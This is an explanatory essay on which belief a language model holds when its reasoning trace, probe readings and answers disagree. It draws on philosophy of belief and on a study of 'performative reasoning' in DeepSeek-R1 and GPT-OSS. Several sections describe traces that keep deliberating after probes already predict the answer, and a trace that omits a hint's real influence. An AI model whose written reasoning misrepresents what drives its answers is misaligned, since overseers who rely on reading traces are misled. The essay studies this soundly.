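# Which belief a language model holds when its reasoning trace and internal representations disagree

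## The three sources of evidence about what a model believes

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent ones write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Researchers who want to know what such a model believes can read the trace, measure the network's internal activity while it runs, or look at what the model goes on to answer and do. When these sources disagree, they raise an old question about people, which is what someone believes, if anything, when the evidence about their belief conflicts.

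Suppose a model is asked whether (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Mars has the shortest day. In its trace, the model writes that Saturn spins fast enough to bulge at the equator and concludes "probably B". At that point a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its internal numbers, gives C a probability of 0.9. The trace ends there, and the model answers C. C is correct, but a model could hold a false belief just as firmly as a true one. Did the model believe B when it wrote "probably B", or C all along, or neither?

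### How a model produces each of them

All three kinds of evidence come from one process, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes. The model turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "Saturn" carries information only about that token. The vectors then pass through many layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network refines the result. The model uses the last token's vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the model again.

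The activations are the vectors a model computes at every layer for each token, and they belong to a single run. Training fixes the weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input and stay the same from run to run. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects this difference to an older distinction between dispositional beliefs and judgments. Someone asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, whereas a judgment is the event of actively concluding that something is so. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode judgments. If so, activations from a single question are at best evidence of a judgment, and showing that the model has a lasting belief requires further evidence.

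The trace consists of the tokens that the model writes between the markers that open and close its reasoning. Each token becomes input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate step and then use it, though nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. Behavior includes the final answer and everything else the model does, such as its answers to the same question in other words, or its choices in a task where the length of Jupiter's day matters. The planet case provides little behavioral evidence, only the letter C.

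The words "probably B" and the probe's 0.9 both come from the activations of a single run. The network used those activations to compute the next token, and the probe used them to compute a forecast. The network isn't built with one part that favours C and another that talks about B, so any claim that it holds two opinions has to be supported by measurement.

### The measuring tools, and what each can establish

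To build a probe, researchers run a model on many inputs, record the activations, label each record with what they want to predict, and train a small classifier on the pairs. They then test it on new inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

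The meaning of a probe's output depends on the labels used to train it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) labelled activations with the model's own eventual answer, right or wrong. With those labels, the 0.9 in the planet case is a forecast that the model will answer C. Researchers train truth probes on true and false statements instead, so a truth probe measures something different and could give a different result for "Jupiter has the shortest day". A probe's accuracy also depends on its design. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used a probe that learns which tokens of the trace to weigh most heavily. They trained it on traces cut at random lengths, which let them take a reading at any point.

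A probe establishes a correlation, so the classifier may have found information that the network contains but never uses. Chalmers reports the standard complaint that such correlations are easy to find. People disagree about how much more a probe has to show.

The logit lens requires no trained classifier. A language model already contains a function that turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, and nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the earlier layers. This gives a provisional next-token prediction for each layer, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. Just before the model in the planet case writes its letter, the lens might show B ahead in a middle layer even if C is ahead at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) develops the idea, treating every layer as a small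 update to a latent prediction. This evidence is also correlational. Course notes from Northeastern University point out that early layers may not store information in the format the last layer uses, in which case the function's output for those layers is misleading. The lens also shows only the next token, which in the middle of a trace may be "the" regardless of what the model will answer.

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the trace up to some point and reports which answer, if any, the reasoning has reached. Boppana and colleagues let their monitor return "N/A" to make it less likely to solve the question itself and report its own answer as the trace's. A monitor measures what a reader can infer from the text, but it cannot establish whether the text influenced the answer.

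In forced answering, researchers cut the trace short, insert a request for the final answer, and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. Because this changes what the model has to work with, it yields causal evidence, chiefly about the trace. If the model already answers C after a tenth of its reasoning, it did not need the rest to reach C. This does not prove that the model had settled on C before the request. It does some further computation after the cut and may settle on an answer only then, as a person interrupted mid-thought might. The inserted request is also text that the model did not write, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this affects some of their results for smaller models.

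Steering directly tests whether activations influence a model's output. Researchers alter the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. In the Othello work, they changed a pattern that stood for a black piece on square e4 into one for a white piece, and the network then made moves that suited a white piece there. In the planet case, researchers would push the activations away from the probe's pattern for C and towards its pattern for B. If the final answer changed to B, that would be good evidence that the network was using what the probe had found. If the answer didn't change, the probe might have found information the network doesn't use, but the push might also have been too weak, or the network might carry the same information elsewhere.

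Even a successful intervention can show less about a model's beliefs than it seems to. Chalmers describes a related method that edits a model's weights until it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model will advise a visitor to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it does not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally be able to do both.

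### Three accounts of belief

Which of these measurements counts most depends partly on what a belief is. On the representational account, a subject believes something when an internal representation with that content plays the right part in its thinking. The subject must be able to call up the representation for inference and use it in deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this account. A representationalist looks first at the activations (and, for lasting beliefs, the weights) and wants evidence from steering as well as probes. In the planet case, the verdict would be C if the state behind the 0.9 produced the answer and would also serve in related inferences, such as that a clock on Jupiter would need fewer than ten hours.

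Dispositionalists regard the inner structure as incidental. For them, to believe that Jupiter has the shortest day is to have a pattern of tendencies: to say so when asked, to be surprised by evidence against it, to draw conclusions from it, and to rely on it in making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head. A dispositionalist therefore looks first to a wide range of behavior, including what the model would do in circumstances that have not come up. The answer C is only one of the many manifestations needed. Some dispositionalists also count private episodes such as inner speech, and they could give the trace some weight if it resembles inner speech closely enough. Eric Schwitzgebel, who is one of them,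 treats a subject with only part of the pattern as a borderline case, an idea he developed for people as in-between belief.

Interpretationism also starts from behavior but emphasizes explanation. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) presents Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as holding that to have a belief is to behave in ways that an observer can suitably interpret as rational given that belief. Verbal behavior counts, so an interpretationist has to make sense of both "probably B" and the final answer C. One interpreter may hold that the model leaned towards B and changed its mind at the last moment, another that it favored C throughout and wrote down a stray guess. Both interpretations fit this behavior. Further behavior might favor one of them, but Dennett and Davidson accept that two interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is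 correct. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly assesses belief attributions by how well they predict a model's outputs. It leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular internal state.

None of the three accounts puts the trace first. This is a little surprising, since the trace is the only source whose content is already written out in sentences.

### Quasi-belief

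Many people deny that language models have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of a believer. This is the interpretationist's definition of belief word for word, but Chalmers only stipulates what a new term means and does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He says quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has some. We can therefore ask whether the model quasi-believed B or C without first deciding whether it has a mind.

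Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. If a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, he argues, then the term describes a prediction about a context rather than a psychological state. The objection has some force for opinions that flip so easily, but less for answers that stay the same under rewording, which experimenters can check. The planet case raises a different problem. Because the definition of quasi-belief mentions only behavior, it is not neutral between the sources of evidence. A probe reading can help someone predict what the model will do, but it cannot by itself make something a quasi-belief. Anyone who wants activations to count directly needs a broader concept, such as the "generalized propositional attitudes" in Chalmers's paper on interpretability, which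 cover any state that represents the world as being some way and do not require a mind.

### Kinds of disagreement

In the planet example, the trace reaches one conclusion and the final answer gives another. Small changes to the example produce other kinds of disagreement, and they are not all about the same thing.

Suppose the trace had gone through the four planets without settling on any, while the probe's output for C was 0.9 from the first line. A text monitor would return "N/A", and the trace might contain nothing that contradicts C. The question is whether the model had already reached an answer that its text did not disclose.

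Or suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours Jupiter, and this tips the model towards C, but the trace argues for C only from facts about rotation. The trace, the probe and the answer all agree on C, but the trace leaves out the professor's influence, so the disagreement is about why the model chose C. To detect it, researchers need a comparison, such as the same question with the professor's opinion removed.

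A model's statement can also conflict with a truth probe, a classifier that researchers train on true and false sentences, even when there is no reasoning trace. For example, the model might answer a direct question by saying that Saturn has the shortest day, while the probe marks that statement as false. How to interpret the conflict depends on whether the probe detects truth as the model represents it or only something that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

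The last kind of conflict appears only across many answers. For example, a model might output the statement that an applicant's name should make no difference to a loan, but over several hundred applications approve people with one set of names more often than equally qualified people with another. Each decision might be defensible on its own, but the statistical pattern conflicts with the general statement. Researchers can find this conflict without looking at the activations.

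## People who sincerely say one thing and act on another

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends seventy feet beyond the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the bottom. Soon after it opened in 2007, a reporter saw a visitor clinging to the glass side with one hand and to a security guard with the other, too frightened to move towards the middle. She presumably believed that the floor would hold her, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it. In *Alief and Belief* (2007), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses visitors like her to ask what is happening in the mind of someone who is sure they are safe but trembles anyway.

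The conflict goes further in Juliet, a fictional white philosophy professor in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and sincerely defends that view. Yet on the first day of term, her black students never look bright to her. When one makes a good point, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, even though her black students make good points just as often. The bias affects her grading, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she does for a white applicant. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it, sometimes by being so generous to black students that she becomes condescending.

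Schwitzgebel describes an absent-minded driver, Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. Ben realizes at once that he will need another route. But the next morning he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees it, and he does the same the morning after. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and when he plans his errands he overlooks that the new route goes past the dry cleaner's.

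### Alief

Gendler answers that the visitor believes the walkway is safe but also has a different kind of state, which she calls an alief. A typical alief has representational, affective and behavioral parts. Here, these are the appearance of a cliff edge underfoot, a feeling of fear, and the readying of a movement, such as tensing the muscles to step back. An alief makes the movement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, which is why many visitors hesitate and then walk on.

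She calls alief associative because experience, either the person's own or their ancestors', has linked these parts into a cluster. The sight of a drop brings on the fear and the urge to retreat without the visitor having to infer that she is in danger. Alief is automatic in that something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets it off, whether or not they want it to and sometimes without their noticing. Like belief, it can be dispositional, so a person has the alief about heights whenever the sight of a drop would trigger the reaction.

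Gendler first rules out more familiar explanations. The visitor isn't deceiving anyone, herself included, since she openly says the floor is safe. Forgetfulness doesn't explain such cases either. Gendler once left her wallet at home, borrowed cash from a friend, and began searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in while explaining that she didn't have it with her. The visitor isn't hedging against a small risk either. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but will do so if they are late for a train, and he called their attitude half-belief. The fear of heights doesn't go away like that when the stakes rise. Gendler expects that she would cross a glass bridge to rescue her child but would still shudder on the way.

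Gendler argues that the visitor does not also believe she is in danger, because beliefs change when we learn that they are false, and the visitor keeps trembling however well she understands the engineering. The visitor's bets and inferences also fit the belief that the floor is safe.

Imagination is a better candidate, because people can imagine what they know to be false. Gendler argues against it using experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. Participants watched sugar go into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing which bottle got which label. They were then reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labelled as cyanide, perhaps because they imagined that it held poison. But in a follow-up where the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", participants were still reluctant, though somewhat less so.

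Gendler argues that believing something means treating it as true, and imagining it means treating it as true in make-believe. The participants knew there was no cyanide in the bottle, and imagining what the second label described meant imagining that there was none, so neither explains why they hesitated. Even if they had to imagine poison to understand the word "not", it would still be puzzling that a scene they had already rejected made them hesitate. An association explains the hesitation easily, because the word "cyanide" can cause alarm regardless of the other words on the label. Gendler adds that people can imagine almost anything at will but can change their aliefs only indirectly, for example by building new habits.

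The label experiment is good evidence that a word can affect people regardless of its role in a sentence. Critics of alief have focused on the further question of whether the representation, the fear and the readied movement make up a single state.

### Five verdicts on Juliet

Schwitzgebel distinguishes five views of what Juliet believes. Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman defend the view that she believes what she judges to be true. On this view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, and her contrary reactions belong to some other category, such as alief. They reserve "belief" for the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Zimmerman adds that we don't treat absent-minded people as ignorant. It would be silly to argue with Ben to persuade him that the bridge is closed.

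Schwitzgebel objects that the mind doesn't divide neatly into judgments that respond to evidence and habits that don't. Habits often respond to evidence, as when someone starts parking in a new lot and immediately begins leaving the office in a different direction. Explicit judgments can resist evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their view of race and intelligence if good evidence against it began to appear. The main difficulty is that Juliet makes judgments on both sides, since she judges that the races are equal but also that a particular applicant isn't especially capable. Anyone who holds that belief follows judgment therefore needs a reason to count her general judgment and disregard the particular ones.

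David Hunter takes the opposite view of at least some such cases. He would say that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from that belief, as a smoker might want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Schwitzgebel admits that if he had to choose, he would ascribe the racist belief to her, because it better captures how she treats people from day to day. But this verdict leaves out how she weighs evidence, which side she takes in an argument, and what she concludes on reflection, all of which are normally part of believing something. In rejecting the racist view, she already lacks some of the tendencies of someone who believes it.

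Perhaps Juliet's belief changes with the situation, so that she believes in equality during a debate and stops believing in it when she faces a new class. Darrell Rowbottom treats some cases this way, and the account fits Ben quite well, since he seems to have the right belief while reading the email and to lose it in the car. It is harder to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also show both attitudes at once, as when Schwitzgebel imagines her grading a black student's essay on intellectual equality and undervaluing it while agreeing with its conclusion.

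Brie Gertler seems to hold that people in cases like Juliet's have both of the conflicting beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless we also explain in which respects Juliet thinks and acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have explained that, he sees nothing useful in adding that she believes a proposition and its negation. On his dispositional account, she couldn't fully believe both, because the tendencies that make up one belief exclude too many of those that make up the other.

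His own verdict is that it isn't quite right to say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, or to say that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. We can call it stable when a child wants to play games on it and unstable when a friend needs to print a dissertation, but an accurate description has to say when it crashes. Likewise, someone choosing sides for a debate can say that Juliet believes in equality, and a black student warning another about her class can say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel argues that the other main accounts of belief should allow for such cases too. An internal representation can play only part of the role of a belief, and behavior can fit an interpretation only partly. (He also has a practical reason for his view, which is that equating belief with judgment makes it too easy to think oneself free of prejudice.)

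The in-between verdict also faces objections. Ben seems to know all along that the bridge is closed, and most epistemologists think that knowing something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel replies that knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency, so Ben can know the bridge is closed without fully believing it. Albahari (2013) raises a more general objection in *Alief or belief?*. She compares a calm visitor to the Skywalk with Fiona, who has a phobia of heights and is panicking on the glass. Both sincerely say that the walkway is safe, would bet on it, and draw the same conclusions from it. We explain the calm visitor's statements and bets by saying that he believes it is safe, and Albahari thinks it would be inconsistent not to explain Fiona's the same way. The same argument applies to Juliet, whose belief in equality seems to be the obvious explanation of what she says in debates. Schwitzgebel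 can answer that a tendency to judge and argue in a certain way explains those statements well enough, and that if she fully believed in equality, we would expect her to grade more fairly than she does.

Schwitzgebel and Gendler agree about the Skywalk. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on the glass floor believes it is solid, because the man's reactions depart from that belief in only a few respects, and there is a good excuse for those departures. Juliet's reactions depart from the belief she professes in many respects, including the inferences she draws about particular people. Schwitzgebel and Gendler therefore disagree about how far alief can be extended beyond cases like the Skywalk.

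### Is alief a distinct state?

In *Against Alief* (2012), Mandelbaum doubts that alief exists, and he considers whether its content would be propositional or associative. If the content is propositional, meaning that it is structured as a claim that can be true or false, like "that bottle contains cyanide", he argues that aliefs look like ordinary mental states. Believing that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run, and beliefs too can be unconscious or triggered by one's surroundings. If the content is purely associative, just a series of ideas such as cyanide, danger and avoidance, alief would be something new, but Mandelbaum thinks it couldn't explain the behavior that Gendler introduced it to explain.

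His first argument for this is that participants avoid that particular bottle, and not the window or the experimenter. Merely having the ideas of cyanide, danger and avoidance one after another wouldn't explain this, and a picture of the bottle would only add one more idea to the series. To direct the avoidance at the bottle, the mind has to represent the bottle as dangerous, and that representation has a propositional structure.

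Mandelbaum also argues that these supposed associations respond to inference. He cites research in which people offered more for clothing that a celebrity they admired had worn, but the premium was much smaller if the clothing had been washed since. Few people would say that a film star leaves an essence in a bandana. Yet people react as if he did and washing removed it, which looks like a conclusion drawn from two premises. Mandelbaum argues that associations alone don't explain the lower offers, because people don't have bad associations with cleanliness. He suspects that the responsible state is an ordinary belief, unconscious and acquired without good reasons, and that people often have contradictory beliefs.

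Gendler could reply that people reason from their beliefs in such cases, while an alief supplies the attraction. Mandelbaum answers that no belief the buyers would admit to could serve as the premise, since they don't think there is an essence to wash off. But Gendler mentions another of Rozin's findings that fits Mandelbaum's view less neatly. People hesitate to wear a laundered shirt if someone they dislike once wore it. If they reasoned that washing removes a person's essence, the shirt should no longer bother them. At best, inference affects some of these reactions and leaves others partly untouched, which would be strange if they came from an ordinary belief.

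A reply to the other half of the dilemma is that two states can have the same content but differ in what they do, as a belief and a hope that it will rain differ. Mandelbaum suggests that alief could count as a separate state if some propositional contents turned out to be unresponsive to evidence. Albahari defends alief on the grounds that it differs from belief in biological function. She proposes that a belief has the function of tracking how things are, and that it combines with desires to guide action. An alief serves to speed up reactions by preparing feelings and movements in advance, and the person's beliefs then determine whether this preparation leads to action. On Albahari's account, the visitor's belief that the floor is safe directs her walk, while her alief makes her shake and hesitate as she goes.

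Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, identifies two features that would set alief apart from belief: it isn't subject to a standard of accuracy, and it can lead to action without a desire. She questions whether the line between alief and belief separates states that respond poorly to reality from states that respond well. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that before players could report any difference between the decks, they began to sweat when about to draw from the bad ones and started to favor the good ones. Most couldn't explain what was wrong with the bad decks until about the eightieth card. Other researchers think players consciously knew more than the study's questions revealed, but agree that players didn't have to consult that knowledge to choose well.

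Reflection can also lead people away from the truth. In a 1959 experiment, participants spent an hour on tedious tasks and then took either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks more favorably, apparently because $1 was too little to justify what they had said. When Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack used a similar method in 2004, low pay changed people's explicit attitudes but not their automatic ones. The considered attitude changed for a reason other than evidence. Nagel's examples weaken Gendler's reason for reserving the word "belief" for what people endorse on reflection, though they don't rule out the existence of alief.

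Animals are a further problem for the view that belief requires the ability to tell appearance from reality, since on that view a cat may have only aliefs. A hungry cat and a full one behave differently towards the same hidden food, and the usual explanation is that they have the same belief about where it is but different desires. Albahari concludes that animals have beliefs, though less sophisticated ones than ours, and that acting on a picture of the world can therefore be enough for belief without reflective judgment.

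### Different verdicts for different cases

Albahari thinks most philosophers in this debate are mistaken to look for one verdict that fits every case. On her view, a person believes something if they sincerely judge it to be so and also reason and bet accordingly. Acting and feeling as a believer would is also enough. To tell whether someone's contrary reactions also amount to a belief, she sets aside their reflective statements and asks how they would act and feel, given the same desires, if they really believed the opposite of what they say.

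An ordinary Skywalk visitor who believed she was in danger would be terrified and try to get off. Ordinary visitors only tremble, so Albahari concludes that they believe the walkway is safe but have a contrary alief. Fiona, who has a phobia, acts and feels as if her life were at risk, so Albahari concludes that she believes both that the walkway is safe and that it isn't. Albahari also ascribes contradictory beliefs to Juliet, whose everyday conduct looks to Albahari like that of any racist. But if a person's conduct generally fits her egalitarian convictions and only a psychological test reveals a bias, Albahari regards the bias as an alief.

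Albahari also considers absent-minded people, such as someone who flips a light switch although he knows that the bulb is broken. She says that he believes the bulb is broken, but that an in-between belief to the contrary produced the action. An alief alone doesn't explain what he did, because he did more than ready a movement, and his mistake is too brief and too easy to correct to count as a full belief that the lamp works. Ben is harder to fit into this scheme, because he makes his mistake on successive days and it affects his planning as well as his driving.

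A theory that treats the nervous visitor and the phobic alike seems to miss a difference between them. But Albahari's test gives a less clear result for Juliet than Albahari suggests. As Schwitzgebel describes her, Juliet reacts with immediate, visceral disgust to blatant racism, and a person who really thought black people less intelligent might well not. Some of her unreflective reactions are therefore egalitarian, so the evidence is mixed even if we set aside everything she says on reflection.

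### More than one map

If Juliet does have contradictory beliefs, we need to know which of them will guide her and when. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* develops a way to describe this. Philosophers often compare a person's beliefs to a single map that the person steers by. On a fragmented model, a person has an atlas and uses different maps for different tasks or circumstances. Each map may be internally consistent even if some contradict others.

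Egan's main example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Egan points out that representing Lewis's beliefs as a single contradictory map would predict the wrong behavior, because Lewis didn't act as if Princeton had an impossible geometry. In Egan's version, Lewis points one way for north when he is on the street and another way when he is on the train, and in each place he acts sensibly given a consistent picture of the town. The fragmented model represents his beliefs as two maps, both of which show the street and the railway as parallel, along with a record of when he uses each.

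Ben's mistake closely resembles another of Egan's examples. During a power cut, a friend of Egan's saw the television go dark and went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do. If Ben's case is similar, he draws on one set of beliefs to answer questions about his commute and another to drive, and only the first includes the bridge closure.

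Fragmented models can allow for Juliet being on both sides at once, unlike the view that she shifts from one belief to another. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about a strong chess player who is hopeless at explaining strategy. The player can play an expert game while giving his friends sincere, terrible advice, so one body of beliefs guides his moves while another guides what he says. Similarly, when Juliet undervalues an essay whose conclusion she accepts, we could say that one body of beliefs guides her assessment of the thesis and another guides her assessment of the student.

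Egan acknowledges that this flexibility could make the model trivial. If we may assign a new map to every action, we can "explain" any behavior, but the explanation is only a list of what the person did. Fragments therefore have to cover a reasonably wide range of behavior. The beliefs that explain Juliet's grading should also predict something else, such as how she will assess job applicants or how much wit she will expect from a cashier. Schwitzgebel's description of her meets that condition. He would still ask how information passes between the separate bodies of belief and how much they have in common, since Juliet presumably relies on the same information about universities and essays in both. Egan thinks it is an open question how different the two approaches ultimately are. Both replace a simple "yes" or "no" with an account of what guides Juliet in which circumstances, though a fragmentationist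 can add that each guiding state is a belief.

### Measuring implicit bias

Psychologists have looked for conflicts like Juliet's in real people. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort faces and words into categories as quickly as they can. In one round, for example, they press the same key for black faces and unpleasant words, and in another, the same key for black faces and pleasant words. If they are slower or make more mistakes in the second round, researchers infer that they associate black people more strongly with unpleasant things. The test measures how easily people make these pairings, not their stated opinions.

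Scores on the test correlate only weakly with the attitudes that people report. This could mean that people have automatic attitudes that differ from their considered ones, or that the test is a noisy measure of a single attitude. Experiments that change one kind of attitude without the other can help decide between these explanations. Nagel describes a study by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2006), who showed white Americans a long stream of images and words that often paired black people with positive items and white people with negative ones. The participants didn't notice the pattern. Afterwards they took a related test, which measures how fast people recognize positive and negative words after seeing a black or a white face. The usual bias had disappeared, but the participants answered questionnaires about race no differently from a control group. In a further experiment, the effect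 of the pairings was still present two days later. Gawronski and Strack's experiment with payments changed what people reported but not their automatic attitudes. A noisy measure of a single attitude wouldn't easily produce both results.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of state such tests detect. Gendler would call it an alief, while Mandelbaum thinks that some implicit bias may come from unconscious beliefs. How deep-seated the state is is also unclear. Schwitzgebel mentions a study by Ashby Plant and colleagues (2009), who claimed that bias on the Implicit Association Test fell dramatically among people with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Such a drop might mean that implicit attitudes respond to evidence, or just that scores depend on which black people participants have recently had in mind.

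Schwitzgebel thinks a biased score might cast doubt on the depth of someone's egalitarianism but may not be enough to show that they are racist in the way Juliet is. Her bias affects whom she hires, how she grades, and what she expects of strangers. To find out whether a real person is like her, researchers would have to observe those things as well as reaction times.

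## Traces that keep deliberating after the answer is predictable

Boppana and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" means. Before R1 had written any of its trace, a probe that predicts its final answer from its activations gave option B a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, but the probe's output didn't change. They call it performative reasoning when a trace keeps deliberating although a probe can already predict the final answer.

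Juliet makes judgments on both sides, but R1 hadn't yet written any answer that could conflict with B, so it isn't obvious that its trace and activations disagree.

### Easy and hard questions

To see how common this is, Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 120B for anyone to download. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions require little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve.

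At successive points in each trace, they compared predictions of the model's final answer from the probe, forced answering, and a text monitor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). The monitor had to look for signs that the model favored or rejected an option, treat a mere description of an option as neutral, and return "N/A" rather than guess.

Linear probes on single tokens predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, when chance is 25%. An attention probe, which draws on all the tokens so far, averaged 88% across all positions in the trace. An identical probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the attention probe didn't score well simply because it was powerful enough to fit any labels. But it may still have combined information that R1 itself hadn't yet combined.

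Forced answering makes that possibility less worrying, because the model itself has to produce the answer. On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Some of the monitor's delay comes from its instructions, which favor "N/A" over an early guess. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

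Boppana's team quantified this difference with a performativity rate. They plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, smoothed the curves, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. If the probe's accuracy rose from 80% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rose from 20% to 90%, the rate would be roughly 0.55, because the monitor gained 70 points and the probe only 15. A rate near zero means both improved at a similar speed as the model wrote more.

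For R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also looks performative. Because the rate compares slopes, it would also be zero if the monitor lagged behind the probe by a constant amount, and on GPQA-Diamond the probe did stay somewhat ahead. The probe was also weaker there because it was trained only on MMLU-Redux questions. But forced answering requires no training and gave R1 almost the same rate, 0.010, so the weaker probe doesn't explain R1's low rate.

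Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. DeepSeek offers smaller models that it trained to imitate R1. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, probes could predict R1's answers much earlier in the trace than the smallest model's. For the smallest model, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. R1 may recall answers that the smallest model has to work out.

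### Second thoughts and early exits

The case that the deliberation was only for show would be stronger if a model wrote "wait" or "let me reconsider" while the probe remained confident. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step at which a trace backtracked, announced a realization or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. These traces contained 0.020 such events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

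The claim in the paper's abstract that these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. The comparison also doesn't strictly measure shifts, because a trace whose probe output stayed at 80% throughout would fall into the less confident group.

If "wait" marks the moment when a model changes its mind, the probe's output should change at about the same time. This happened in one trace, where R1 was answering a question about Python 3 and at first favored the option that would have been right for Python 2. When it noticed the difference at step 38, both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another option. Across many traces, the timing was inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's output as elsewhere, as if the text described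 a change that had already happened. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and some of the comparisons for GPT-OSS showed the opposite. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps and the size of shift that the researchers chose.

The probe can also be used to stop a trace early, with the option the probe rates most likely taken as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by about two-thirds on MMLU-Redux and a third on GPQA-Diamond, with little or no loss of accuracy. The table lists the token savings and performativity rates for both models.

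| Model and question set | Rate, probe against monitor | Rate, forced answering against monitor | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

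On easy questions, most of the text was unnecessary for getting the right letter. But because the probe supplies the answer here, being able to cut the text doesn't by itself show that the model had settled on an answer.

### Forecasting an answer and believing it

Boppana and colleagues describe the probe's output as the model's internal belief. But the probe only forecasts which letter the model will give. A waiter who has served the same customer for years may correctly predict her order before she opens the menu, although she hasn't decided yet. An accurate probe could likewise have found a leaning, or information that will lead to a decision later. (Truth probes aim at something closer to belief but have problems of their own.)

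Forced answering adds evidence about what the model does when it has to answer immediately. If R1 gives B before any reasoning and again at every later step, it has a stable tendency to answer B. A dispositionalist would count that tendency as only one part of believing that B is correct. It would also matter whether R1 relied on B when answering a related question, and whether a bad argument for C would sway it. The experiments don't test either of these.

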